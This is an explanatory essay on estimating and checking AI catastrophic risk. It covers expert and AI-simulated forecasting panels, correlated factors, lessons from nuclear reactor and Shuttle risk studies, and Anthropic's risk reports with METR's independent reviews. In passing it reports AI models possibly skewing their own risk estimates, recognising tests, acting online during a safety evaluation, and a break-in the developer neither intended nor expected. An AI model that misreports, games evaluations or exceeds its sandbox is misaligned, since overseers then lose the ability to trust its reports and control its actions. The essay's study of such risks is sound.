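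This is encouraging, but predicting one benchmark score from similar scores is much easier than predicting how many criminals will take up ransomware. The panels' ranges were also less reliable than their best guesses, containing the true value only 39% to 80% of the time, depending on the benchmark. When Lorenz and Fritz repeated a 2019 study of melting ice sheets, both panels' central estimates for 2050 under high warming were about half the human experts' figure. The two panels' estimates for 2300 differed by a factor of 2.6.

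Giving one model several invented identities adds little variety to its estimates. On the ransomware questions, estimates from different identities played by the same model differed by 2.4 percentage points at first, and by only 0.5 points after they saw a summary of the panel's views. After the summary, estimates from different models playing the same identity still differed by 4.4 points. Five identities played by one model therefore provide far less information than five independent experts. Analysts would learn more by using models from several companies and treating the differences between their estimates as a sign of uncertainty.

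Jackson and colleagues also worry that this method uses AI models to judge the danger of AI models. A capable model might understand what its estimate is for and skew its answer. Using another company's model reduces this risk but doesn't remove it, because companies train their models on much of the same text. For now, simulated experts seem most useful for tasks where a person can check the result, such as finding badly worded questions or showing how an estimate changes with new evidence.

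### Asking for the parts or for the total

The AI safety researcher Fabien Roger doubts that SaferAI should build its estimates from so many narrow questions. Roger would show cybersecurity experts everything known about a new AI model and ask them directly how much harm it will do in a year.

Roger's main reason is that attackers and defenders adapt. If a type of attack becomes very profitable, many more criminals will try it. If losses get bad enough, companies will spend more on defence and governments may intervene. Defenders may also use AI to find the flaws in their own software first. Experts who estimate the total can consider all of this, whereas a fixed formula includes only what its designers put in. Roger thinks leaving out one consideration this large could matter more than any error in the narrow estimates.

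SaferAI's researchers reply that experts find narrow questions easier to reason about. If experts had to estimate total harm, each might imagine a different situation, and nobody could tell whether they disagreed about the facts or had answered different questions. Separate estimates also show where the risk comes from, which helps people choose safeguards.

Roger doesn't think easier agreement is an advantage. If experts agree on every part but not on the total, they must disagree about how to combine the parts. Asking them only about the parts hides this disagreement by using a formula that the organisers chose and most of the experts might reject.

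The two sides agree on some points. Roger wants experts to explain their forecasts, with calculations where these help, so that others can check them. SaferAI's researchers accept that treating attack and defence as fixed is probably their models' biggest weakness. They also don't know whether asking easier questions still helps once they multiply the answers together.

There is little evidence to decide the matter. SaferAI's researchers cite a standard textbook that lists three studies from 1988 to 1996 in which breaking a question into parts improved the estimates. They admit that this may not carry over to AI risk. The ransom question also gives them some support, since Lorenz and Fritz could find and fix the mistake only because the ransom had its own question.

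However, the human and simulated experts agreed closely on the probabilities, yet their estimates of the total risk still differed by up to a factor of ten. Experts can therefore agree on most parts of an estimate and still disagree on the risk. Experts at a workshop described by Jackson and colleagues were also sceptical of very detailed models, because they thought extra detail can make a result look more accurate than it is when the data are poor.

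A randomised experiment could settle much of this. Researchers would give a large group of experts the same briefing, ask half of them to estimate totals and the other half to estimate the parts, and see whose answers were more accurate. Either method could get a few questions right by luck, so they would need perhaps 30 whose answers will be known within a year, such as how much ransom victims in a given industry pay. Some of the questions should give attackers and defenders time to react, because Roger expects the formula to fail there. A third group could estimate the parts, see the total they imply and then adjust it, which might work better than either method alone.

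SaferAI would like to check the detailed estimates against direct ones, but has lacked the time and the money to pay experts. A cheaper first step would be to ask the experts in the next study to estimate the total as well. If an expert's total was far from the product of their estimates for the parts, the analysts could ask what the formula had left out.

### Forty-five correlations

Many of the reactions Roger describes are links between factors, like the one between the chance of success and the number of gangs, which SaferAI leaves out. Jackson and colleagues point out that the number of possible links grows quickly, from 10 pairs among five factors to 45 among ten. Most current risk models treat the factors as independent, which sets all these correlations to zero. This is hard to justify, because AI abilities tend to improve together. A model that is good at writing malicious software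 is probably also good at helping it avoid detection.

Suppose an attack has two steps, and each succeeds 10% of the time. If the steps are independent, both succeed in 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%, of attacks. If their outcomes have a correlation of ρ, the probability is

P(both succeed) = p1 × p2 + ρ × √(p1 × (1 − p1) × p2 × (1 − p2))

If two steps each have a 10% chance of success and are independent, the chance that both succeed is 1%. With a correlation of 0.5, it is 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09, or 5.5%, more than five times as high. If each step has a 50% chance of success, the same correlation raises the result only from 25% to 37.5%. Ignoring a positive correlation therefore understates the risk by a larger factor when each step is unlikely, as the steps to a catastrophe often are.

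SaferAI tries to avoid this error by asking experts how likely each step is *given that the previous one succeeded*. In the first example, the correct answer for the second step is then 55%, and 0.1 × 0.55 gives the right total of 5.5%. But the experts have to picture only the attackers who got through the first step, and those attackers are probably more skilled than average. An expert who pictures a typical attacker instead will say 10%.

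Wording the question this way doesn't prevent correlated errors in the estimates. If AI turns out to be more useful to criminals than expected, the analysts will probably have underestimated the number of gangs, the number of attempts and the success rate together. In the earlier ransom-gang example, the central estimate of annual harm with AI was $190 million, and each of the four factors had a 90% chance of lying between half and double its estimate. The table shows how correlation between the errors in those factors affects the result.

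| Correlation between each pair of factors | 90% range for annual harm | Average | Chance of more than $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $48 million to $760 million | $270 million | 2% |
| 0.5 | $21 million to $1.7 billion | $460 million | 11% |
| 1 | $12 million to $3 billion | $790 million | 16% |

Every row has the same central estimate, $190 million, and the same expert answers about each factor. A regulator with a limit of $1 billion might accept the 2% risk in the first row and reject the 11% risk in the second, although the rows differ only in an assumption that nobody asked the experts about.

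Some correlations work in the opposite direction. If more attacks lead companies to improve their defences, the success rate falls as the number of attempts rises, so assuming independence makes the estimate too high. Analysts therefore can't correct for the assumption by always adding a safety margin.

SaferAI's method of drawing all the factors from one expert at a time preserves some of the correlation between them, because an expert who is pessimistic about one factor is often pessimistic about others. Analysts could capture more of the correlation with a copula, a mathematical tool that keeps the range for each factor and specifies how the factors move together. SaferAI decided against this because someone would also have to estimate the correlations. Jackson and colleagues warn that these estimates could be too uncertain to make the copula worthwhile.

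A simpler option is to add one shared cause to the model, such as how useful AI is to criminals in general, and let it influence every factor. For ten factors, this takes ten extra numbers instead of 45. Analysts who can't estimate even those could publish their result twice, once with correlations of zero and once with correlations of 0.5.

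## How can an estimate of a disaster that has never happened be checked?

Experts who agree can still be wrong, and for the worst AI harms there are no past cases to compare with their estimates. Nuclear engineers had the same problem in the early 1970s, when no commercial reactor had suffered a full meltdown. They calculated the probability of one, and reactors have since run long enough to give some idea of how accurate such calculations are.

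### The Reactor Safety Study

In 1953, a statistician at General Electric, which ran the US government's plutonium reactors at Hanford, proposed estimating the chance of a disaster from the small malfunctions that could lead to it. Eight months later, the company realised it could not get realistic probabilities. *WASH-1400* (Bartel, 2016), a history from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), explains that the company's staff could not imagine all the routes to failure. The statisticians also knew too little about reactors, and the engineers too little about statistics. The company kept studying how often individual parts and systems fail, but in 1964 its staff admitted they had not managed to build a full model.

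The Atomic Energy Commission, which promoted nuclear power as well as regulating it, tried again in 1972. Norman Rasmussen, a professor at MIT, and Saul Levine of the commission led a team of more than 50 people for three years. The team used event trees, which trace what might happen after an initial fault, and fault trees, which trace a safety system's failure back to the broken parts and human errors that could cause it. Their Reactor Safety Study, also called WASH-1400, came out in 1975 and estimated the chance of a core melt at about one in 20,000 per reactor-year (one reactor running for one year).

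The NRC, which had taken over regulation by then, announced the results with great confidence. It said in a press release that a person living near a reactor had a one in five billion chance per year of dying in an accident there.

Critics attacked the calculations so strongly that the NRC appointed outside reviewers. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) praised the method but thought the study had "greatly understated" its error ranges. They couldn't tell whether the probabilities were too high or too low. The study had too little data for many of the steps and no good way to allow for a single cause that disables several safety systems at once.

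In its response to Congress that January, the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the study's executive summary and said that it no longer considered the figure for overall risk reliable (Hendrie, 1979). But it supported wider use of the method, and its staff could use the study's estimates to compare designs, though not as the main basis for a regulatory decision. Defenders of the study thought this too harsh. *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* argued that the study's figures were probably pessimistic and, if they were too optimistic, it was by a factor of less than four.

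Two months after the NRC's statement, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The NRC's *The Reactor Safety Study* had named small coolant leaks and operator error as major sources of risk, and both played a part in the accident. Investigators called for more risk assessment, and in 1995 the NRC formally endorsed its use.

The Three Mile Island accident supported the study's list of scenarios more than its estimate of the total meltdown rate. By 2012, American reactors had run for roughly 4,000 reactor-years and had only that one meltdown. At the study's rate, the chance of at least one meltdown in that time was about 18%, so the American record neither confirms nor refutes that rate.

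### Predicted and observed meltdowns

The worldwide record is longer. *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents* (Raju, 2014) counted core damage at eight commercial reactors in 15,247 reactor-years up to the end of 2012. Three of the eight were at Fukushima in Japan, where a tsunami struck in 2011. The table compares this record with several predictions.

| Source of the figure | Reactor-years per core-damage accident |
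|---|---|
| Observed, counting eight reactors | 1,906 |
| Observed, counting Fukushima once | 2,541 |
| Typical plant studies | 10,000 to 100,000 |
| Reactor Safety Study | about 20,000 |
| Areva, for its EPR design | 1.4 million |
| Westinghouse, for its AP1000 design | 2 million |
| India's nuclear operator, for its Russian VVER reactors | 10 million |

The observed rate is 700 to 5,000 times as high as the last three predictions. Raju concludes that such low predictions are incompatible with the record, even if safety has improved exponentially. This argument is convincing for past reactors but less conclusive for the EPR and AP1000, which had not yet operated in 2012. However, their makers were claiming a roughly thousandfold improvement with no operating record to support it.

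The typical plant studies did better, but how much better depends on what counts as an accident. *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (Sornette, Maillart and Kröger, 2012) counts only Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. At one accident per 10,000 reactor-years, the world should have had about 1.5 accidents by 2012, and three or more would happen by chance about 20% of the time. Raju also counts partial meltdowns in France and East Germany, for a total of six separate accidents. At that rate, six or more would happen by chance only about 0.5% of the time. Sornette and colleagues warn against drawing broad conclusions from such small numbers. Anyone who plans to test an AI risk estimate should define the event in advance, or people will argue afterwards about whether it happened.

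Calculated risks come out too low partly because a single event can disable many safety systems at once. Fukushima had 13 backup diesel generators. If each had an independent 10% chance of failing in a given year, the chance of 12 failing in the same year would be about one in 100 billion. The tsunami disabled 12 of them together. Wortman, Kee and Kannan (2021) argue in *Is Core Damage Frequency an Informative Risk Metric?* that the standard calculation can't represent this kind of link between the event that starts an accident and the systems meant to stop it.

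Predictions of damage did worse than predictions of meltdowns. Sornette and colleagues found that nuclear events costing more than $1 billion were about 100 times as frequent as risk studies from the 1970s implied. In their data on 99 incidents, the chance that a loss reaches a given size S is proportional to

1 / S^0.7

A nuclear accident with ten times the losses is only about five times as rare, so the few largest accidents account for most of the total damage. *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (2015) attributes nearly 60% of the damage from all 174 accidents it recorded since 1946 to Fukushima. An analyst who checked a prediction against the loss record in 2010, the year before Fukushima, would have missed more than half of that damage. Loss records for cyberattacks could understate the risk in the same way if the worst attack has yet to happen.

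### The Space Shuttle

The physicist Richard Feynman helped investigate the 1986 breakup of the Space Shuttle *Challenger*. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, he reported that engineers put the chance of losing a Shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. If the managers were right, NASA could have launched a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

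The Shuttle eventually flew 135 missions, and the crews died on two of them. The chance of two or more such losses was about 39% by the engineers' estimate and less than one in a million by the managers'.

The flight record could not have settled the disagreement before the accident. *Challenger* was lost on the 25th shuttle mission, and even if the engineers were right, there was a 79% chance of 24 safe flights in a row. But there was also evidence from earlier rockets, for which a safety officer had found 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought that special care might bring the failure rate below 1 in 100, but probably not to 1 in 1,000. NASA officials dismissed the comparison because those rockets had carried no crew.

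They also had a physical warning from earlier flights, when hot gas had eroded the rubber O-rings that sealed the joints of the booster rockets. In tests, a ring failed only when it was cut three times as deep as the erosion, so officials claimed "a safety factor of three". Feynman objected that the rings were not supposed to erode at all, so any erosion meant that nobody fully understood how they behaved.

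An AI developer that treats a series of uneventful releases as proof of safety repeats the managers' mistake. The Hugging Face break-in resembles the eroded O-rings because the models did something their developer neither intended nor expected, though the result was not a catastrophe.

### What carries over to AI

Reactors are easier to assess than AI models in most respects. Engineers choose every pump and valve in a reactor and can measure how often each one fails, but nobody designs the inside of a language model part by part. Attackers also look for weaknesses in AI models and change their methods when defences improve, which natural hazards such as tsunamis don't do. Reactors run for decades, while developers replace their models within months, so each new model starts with almost no operating record. Since calculations for reactors were sometimes wrong by large factors, there is even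 more reason to doubt very small estimates of the probability of an AI disaster.

AI is easier to test than a nuclear reactor, because testers can run a model thousands of times in a simulated attack but cannot melt down thousands of reactors.

The most useful precedent may be the NRC's 1979 rule that its staff could use risk assessment to find weak points and compare options well before they could trust its estimate of total risk. SaferAI's results fit that rule fairly well. Its finding that AI helps most with three stages of a cyberattack is more useful than its dollar figures, though that finding also needs checking.

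### When the argument itself may be wrong

A calculated probability is correct only if the reasoning behind it is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show how to allow for the chance that it isn't. If X is the disaster and A means that the argument is sound, then

P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

The expression P(X|A) means the probability of X if A is true. Suppose a safety argument puts the risk of a disaster at one in a million. There is a 1% chance that the argument contains a serious flaw, and if it does, the risk is 1%. The total is

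0.000001 × 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.01 ≈ 0.0001

or about one in 10,000, a hundred times the stated figure. Nearly all of the risk comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong. If the developer refined the calculation until it gave one in a billion, the total would hardly change. Halving the chance of a flaw would halve it.

A 1% chance of a flaw is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite audits that found errors in about 88% of spreadsheets in real use, and a study of two leading journals that found mistakes in about 11% of statistical results. They advise assessing the background theory, the model and the arithmetic separately. Suppose reviewers of an AI estimate are 95% sure of the theory, 80% sure that the model includes the important scenarios, and 99% sure of the arithmetic. Their confidence in the whole argument is 0.95 × 0.8 × 0.99, or about 75%. Rechecking the arithmetic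 could raise that to 76% at most.

This correction matters mostly for claims that something is extremely safe. If Righetti's argument for a 1% yearly chance of an AI-enabled epidemic had a 10% chance of being flawed, and the risk were 3% if it was flawed, the estimate would rise only to 1.2%. An error could also mean that the true risk is lower than 1%. An estimate of one in a million leaves far more room for the true figure to be higher than lower.

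As with safety cases, a second, independent argument helps a lot. If it also puts the risk at one in a million and has a 1% chance of being flawed, both arguments will be flawed only once in 10,000 times. If the risk in that case is still 1%, the total risk falls to about two in a million. But two AI risk models that rely on the same benchmark or the same estimate of cybercrime are not independent, so their agreement is much weaker evidence.

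P(X|not A), the risk if the argument fails, is the hardest number to estimate. Someone could make almost any imagined disaster look serious by setting it at 1%. *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument* gives the example of a person with a lottery ticket. The calculation of the odds may be wrong, perhaps because someone has fixed the draw, but that is no reason to think the draw favours this person, so the chance of winning is still tiny. Similarly, an estimate of the risk from AI if the argument fails needs its own evidence, such as how often similar systems have gone wrong.

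### The case against using the numbers

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, raise a more basic objection in their 2024 essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, which considers three ways to justify a probability. Insurers count similar past cases, but no past case is similar enough to human extinction caused by AI. Astronomers can calculate the chance of an asteroid strike from physics, but there is no comparable theory for AI. The third way is personal judgement, and Narayanan and Kapoor see no good reason for a government to act on one person's judgement when another reasonable person rejects it.

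Estimates of the risk from AI differ widely. In a forecasting tournament in 2022, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. Forecasters' records on ordinary questions don't show who is right, because skill at predicting elections may not extend to unprecedented events. If somebody puts a risk at one in 1,000 when it is really one in 100, the disaster will still probably not happen, so the error will very rarely be noticed. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should not restrict people's freedom because of such estimates. They prefer policies that would be worthwhile whether the risk is large or negligible.

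*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) defends the use of rough probabilities. The *Challenger* engineers had no large statistical trials either, but somebody still had to decide whether to launch. Doing nothing about AI is also a choice that depends on some view of the risk. Governments therefore can't avoid judging likelihood, but a rough number may not be good enough for every decision. Jackson and colleagues suggest matching the evidence to the use. Choosing between two safeguards may only require an estimate of which is better, whereas enforcing a limit may require a cautious upper bound.

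A related worry is that counting tiny chances of enormous disasters could justify banning almost anything. *Big Bang, Low Bar* replies that the probabilities people give for an AI disaster are far from tiny. But Narayanan and Kapoor reject those probabilities, so the reply won't persuade them without separate evidence.

Their objection is strongest against estimates of extinction or AI takeover, such as Carlsmith's. It is much weaker for ordinary cybercrime, where analysts have many past cases to count. Biological attacks fall in between, because laboratory trials can measure how much AI helps but not how many people would attempt an attack.

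### Checking the parts

Waiting to see whether a disaster happens is a dangerous and slow way to test an estimate of its probability. Suppose one risk model estimates the chance of an AI catastrophe at 1% a year and another at 0.1%, and a regulator thinks each is equally likely to be right. After ten years without a catastrophe, the regulator's confidence in the first model should fall only from 50% to 48%.

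Forecasts of intermediate steps can be much more informative. Suppose the first model also predicts two serious near misses a year, and the second predicts one every five years. If near misses occur at random, a single year without any should reduce the regulator's confidence in the first model from 50% to 14%. This works only if companies report their near misses, and it doesn't test the models' estimates of how often a near miss becomes a catastrophe. *Expert Opinion and Statistical Evidence* (Apostolakis and Mosleh, 1979) tried something similar for nuclear reactors. It estimated the rate of core melts from operating experience, including near misses, then treated the Reactor Safety Study's figure as one expert's opinion and allowed for the doubts of that study's critics.

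Backtesting compares a model's output with what has already happened, as insurers do when they check flood models against flood records. SaferAI's comparison with recorded ransom payments was a simple backtest, but it tested the number of gangs and their income, not the effect of AI. A harder test would use only information from 2023 to predict ransomware losses in 2025. Even then, the total could be correct only because two errors cancelled out, such as overestimating AI's uplift and underestimating the number of gangs.

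Controlled trials can test the uplift figures directly. Jackson and colleagues suggest comparing a trial's result with the risk model's estimate before adding the result to the model. If analysts add it first, the comparison no longer tests the model. Analysts could publish the estimate before the trial starts, so that nobody can adjust it afterwards.

Modellers can also look for faults without any new data. If a plausible change to one input reverses the conclusion, they know which input to study next. If the ranking of the main causes stays the same when different experts supply the numbers, the model is stable, though it may still be wrong. Participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe also favoured listing each model's assumptions in writing, with the evidence for each. Analysts would then revise the affected assumptions when a new kind of attack or a much more capable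 AI model appeared, without waiting for a yearly review.

Weather forecasters combine several models and give more weight to those that have predicted well. AI risk modellers have almost no record to base such weights on, but comparing their models is still useful. Two models may give different figures for yearly damage but the same ranking of two safeguards by the harm they prevent, and the ranking may be all a regulator needs. If the rankings differ too, the modellers can look for the assumption responsible. Participants at the workshop also warned that many current models cover so few scenarios that their totals are closer to lower bounds. Averaging such totals would still give too low a figure.

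### How well have forecasters done?

Forecasters have often underestimated how fast AI would improve. In 2021, professional forecasters working for the Berkeley researcher Jacob Steinhardt predicted that the best AI score on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, would be about 13% in the middle of 2022, but it was about 50%. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI experts gave it an 8.6% chance. AI models reached that standard in July 2025. Most participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey expected the virology result after 2030, but it had happened by April 2025.

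A risk estimate for a particular year will be too low if it assumes dangerous abilities will come later than they do. Modellers can avoid some of this error by estimating how large the risk would be if a model had a given ability, and then testing for that ability, as SaferAI and the biological survey did.

Forecasters have underestimated AI progress, but they may overestimate how much AI helps people. In Active Site's laboratory trial, AI seems to have helped people less than most forecasters had predicted. Raising every risk estimate to correct for past underestimates of progress would therefore be a mistake.

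A regulator also cannot settle disagreements about long-term risk by trusting the forecasters with the best record on short-term questions. The Forecasting Research Institute scored the short-term questions from the 2022 tournament and found no clear relationship between a participant's accuracy and their estimate of long-term existential risk.

### Guarantees against the worst events

Touzet and colleagues would not rely on probabilities alone for the most severe harms. They reviewed nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations, and found that all five combine probabilities with firm requirements. For example, an airliner must be able to climb safely if an engine fails at the worst moment of take-off, however unlikely that is. Banks must show that they could survive a severe recession. The US Navy's submarine safety programme doesn't accept probabilities as evidence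 for certification, because nobody can verify them. Engineers must instead measure and test the hull to show that it will stay watertight.

Touzet and colleagues want similar guarantees for AI, and argue that the probability of some harms must be zero. They accept that developers can't yet provide this. Reactor designers can test a plant against a fixed list of serious accidents, but nobody has a complete list for a general-purpose AI model, and a model may get around a rule that looked secure. They therefore call for more research into AI systems that can be mathematically proven safe, and into how existing models reach their decisions.

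Nobody can promise zero risk, because every guarantee depends on assumptions. The rule for airliners covers the loss of one engine, but not of all of them. Fukushima's owner had designed the plant to withstand a much smaller tsunami than the one that hit it. The formula from Ord and colleagues also applies to a mathematical proof, since the proof may describe the real system wrongly.

Developers can already make more limited guarantees about a model's surroundings. A developer can't prove that a model will never try to attack a company over the internet, but it can run the model on computers with no outside connection. An inspector can check the cables and network settings without understanding how the model works. This check is necessary because agents in the UK safety evaluation mentioned earlier were able to act online during testing.

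## Who should make the estimate, and who should check it?

Developers hold most of the evidence for a risk estimate, including test results for unreleased models and records of how staff and customers use their models. They also employ many of the people best able to interpret it. But a high estimate may force a developer to delay a release or pay for more safeguards, while other people would suffer most of the harm if the estimate were too low. Even without lying, a developer's analysts can produce a low estimate by choosing a convenient baseline or by ending the analysis when they reach an answer they like.

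### Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic's 2026 scaling policy requires the company to publish regular risk reports. The second, *Risk Report* (2026), was published in August. It is 186 pages long and covers misalignment (models acting on aims their developer didn't intend), the automation of research, and chemical and biological weapons. Cyberattacks are not among its core threat models, as Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report*.

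The conclusions are in words, not numbers. Two of the eight claims behind the misalignment assessment are that it is "very unlikely" that severe, general misalignment has gone unnoticed, and that, if it has, Anthropic is "somewhat likely" to prevent catastrophic harm from it. If one reader takes these phrases to mean 1% and 70%, the chance that such misalignment exists and Anthropic fails to prevent catastrophic harm from it is 0.01 × 0.3, or 0.3%. A reader who takes them to mean 5% and 55% gets about 2.3%, more than seven times as much.

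Anthropic bases its judgement of "very unlikely" on four weaker ones, two rated "unlikely" and two "somewhat unlikely". These judgements draw on experience with earlier models, experiments with training designed to produce misalignment, the training the current models received, and tests of those models. Several weak pieces of evidence can together justify a stronger conclusion, but only if they don't share a flaw. Anthropic lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than it believes, and if they do, more than one of the four judgements could be wrong for the same reason.

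Anthropic's ratings of its own risks do sometimes get worse. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), the company raised its rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low". It also revised its rating for known chemical and biological weapons after disclosing a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in a classifier (an automated filter). The rating for automated research stayed at "low", but with less confidence, because models had reached the top of Anthropic's best tests. Mowshowitz, often a harsh critic of the company, was at first sceptical of the reports but now values them because they contain alarming information that Anthropic didn't have to disclose.

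### What METR found when it checked

METR (2026) reviewed the claims about automated research in Anthropic's first report, from February. It agreed that the risk of a catastrophe was very low, but found that Anthropic's evidence did not establish this. Part of the evidence was a survey about how people used the model. The sample was small, the answer options were coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests and the lack of public reports that the model had automated research in a key field.

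METR also criticised the February report for overlooking that AI could greatly speed up AI research well before fully automating it. By August this had become the main question. Anthropic's public report that month said AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version differed, giving a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97.

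If the central estimate of the acceleration is 1.97 and the uncertainty is wide, the chance that the true figure exceeds two may not be far below half. A reader of "not yet by a factor of 2" would probably have guessed a much smaller chance. METR concluded that the public report understated the acceleration and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR still agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

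On the same day in November, METR published its own estimate, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff had worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or three times. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.

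The main measurement was an index of benchmark scores, which had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. The 1.9 and the 1.97 from Anthropic's private report are close but don't confirm each other, because the 1.9 measures how much faster the models are improving, from any cause, while the 1.97 measures how much AI speeds up the research.

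Anthropic let METR state its main conclusions freely but redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative for them. The company said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR published a table of the evidence it could and couldn't discuss, but some redactions were hard to describe without revealing the redacted information. Much of the redacted evidence also had several plausible interpretations, so readers have to trust METR's judgement as well as its honesty.

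Even so, outsiders learned something from the assessment that they could not have worked out themselves. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could argue that the rate of progress had barely changed. The acceleration is clear only when the unreleased models are included. On November 10, five days after METR published, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met its policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

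### OpenAI's safety cases

OpenAI ties its assessments more closely to particular decisions. In September 2026, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. Ideally these would be full safety cases, but OpenAI calls that an "aspirational north star" because new abilities bring behaviour that is hard to predict, making it difficult to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

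OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, describes one review before a model moves from research to staff use and another before release. The first review matters because a model can do harm before any customer uses it, as the Hugging Face break-in showed. Anthropic also reviews models before its staff use them. OpenAI says its stricter requirements are slowing its releases, which suggests the reviews have some effect.

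A safety case written for one decision is easier to act on than a report covering six months. But the company that wants to go ahead both writes the safety case and decides whether it is good enough. Unless the case includes a figure for the remaining risk, reviewers can't easily compare one model with the next.

### How much risk is acceptable?

An estimate can stop a release only if somebody has decided how much risk is too much. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published policies of 12 companies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One criterion was whether a company defined the most risk it would accept, as a probability and a severity of harm.

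All 12 companies scored below 25% on defining their risk tolerance, and many of their thresholds used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54% overall, but only 39% on analysing and evaluating risk. The companies could therefore improve their governance considerably by copying one another, but they would find few numerical risk tolerances to adopt.

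Most of the team worked at SaferAI, which has some interest in criteria that favour its own kind of risk model. The scores also measure what companies have written down, which may differ from what they do. Still, the missing tolerances are a serious problem for anyone who checks an estimate. METR could show that "not yet by a factor of 2" was misleading because Anthropic had named a factor, but nobody can show in the same way that a risk has stopped being "low".

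### Who else could do it?

Outside evaluators, governments and insurers could each make or check estimates. The table compares them with developers.

| Estimator | Access to evidence | Incentive | Competence | Accountability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Full | Gains from a low estimate | Knows the models best; knows less about attackers and victims | To owners, and to regulators where the law gives them powers |
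| Independent evaluator | What the developer allows | Needs credibility, but also continued access | Strong on testing; few staff | Mostly to its reputation and funders |
| Government institute | By agreement, or by law if it has powers | Depends on what ministers want | Can use secret intelligence on attackers; competes with companies for staff | To government and legislature |
| Regulator with its own risk model | Can demand it where the law allows | Fears blame for a disaster, and also for blocking useful products | Can compare companies; may be slow to update | To courts and legislature |
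| Insurer | What the customer discloses | Loses money if the price is too low, and customers if it is too high | Strong on losses; weak on AI and on events without precedent | To shareholders and insurance regulators |

### Independent evaluators

Evaluators' access has improved quickly. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had access only to Anthropic's internal report. The company could have vetoed their review, though it made no redactions. For the November assessment, METR saw data on training, compute and unreleased models, and had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything important.

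In October 2026, Anthropic announced "employee-like" access for METR in *An update on independent evaluators*. It is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which involves METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. OpenAI's rules for these organisations cover disputes, conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods and publication.

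Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, concludes that it is not. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Gyges objects that Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time, whereas a bank can't remove its supervisor. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges thinks the rules for financial auditors would probably disqualify METR.

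Gyges wrote this in September, and METR's November reviews are evidence against part of the criticism. METR told the public that Anthropic's report understated the acceleration, which an evaluator merely protecting its friends would be unlikely to do. The point about authority still stands. Under Anthropic's own standard, evaluators should not hold equity in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. METR took no payment for the November assessment, but it used free tokens from Anthropic and could not have done the work without the company's permission.

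The choice of evaluator can bias the result even if every evaluator is honest. Suppose five evaluators would estimate the same risk at 0.5%, 0.8%, 1%, 1.5% and 3%. A developer that can guess their views can hire the most optimistic one and get 0.5%, which is half the median. If a regulator assigned the evaluator at random, the average result would be about 1.4%. Having someone other than the developer choose the evaluator is probably an easier improvement than finding an evaluator with no ties to the industry.

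Evaluators can also assess several companies at once, so that the assessment doesn't depend on one company's choice of threat models. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed the risk from misaligned AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. But all four took part voluntarily, and developers are less likely to volunteer if they have more to hide.

### Governments

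Mowshowitz wants Congress to subpoena the full version of METR's assessment. A legislature could get the documents this way, but it would still need people who can interpret them. METR's staff found much of the evidence ambiguous even after eleven weeks inside the company.

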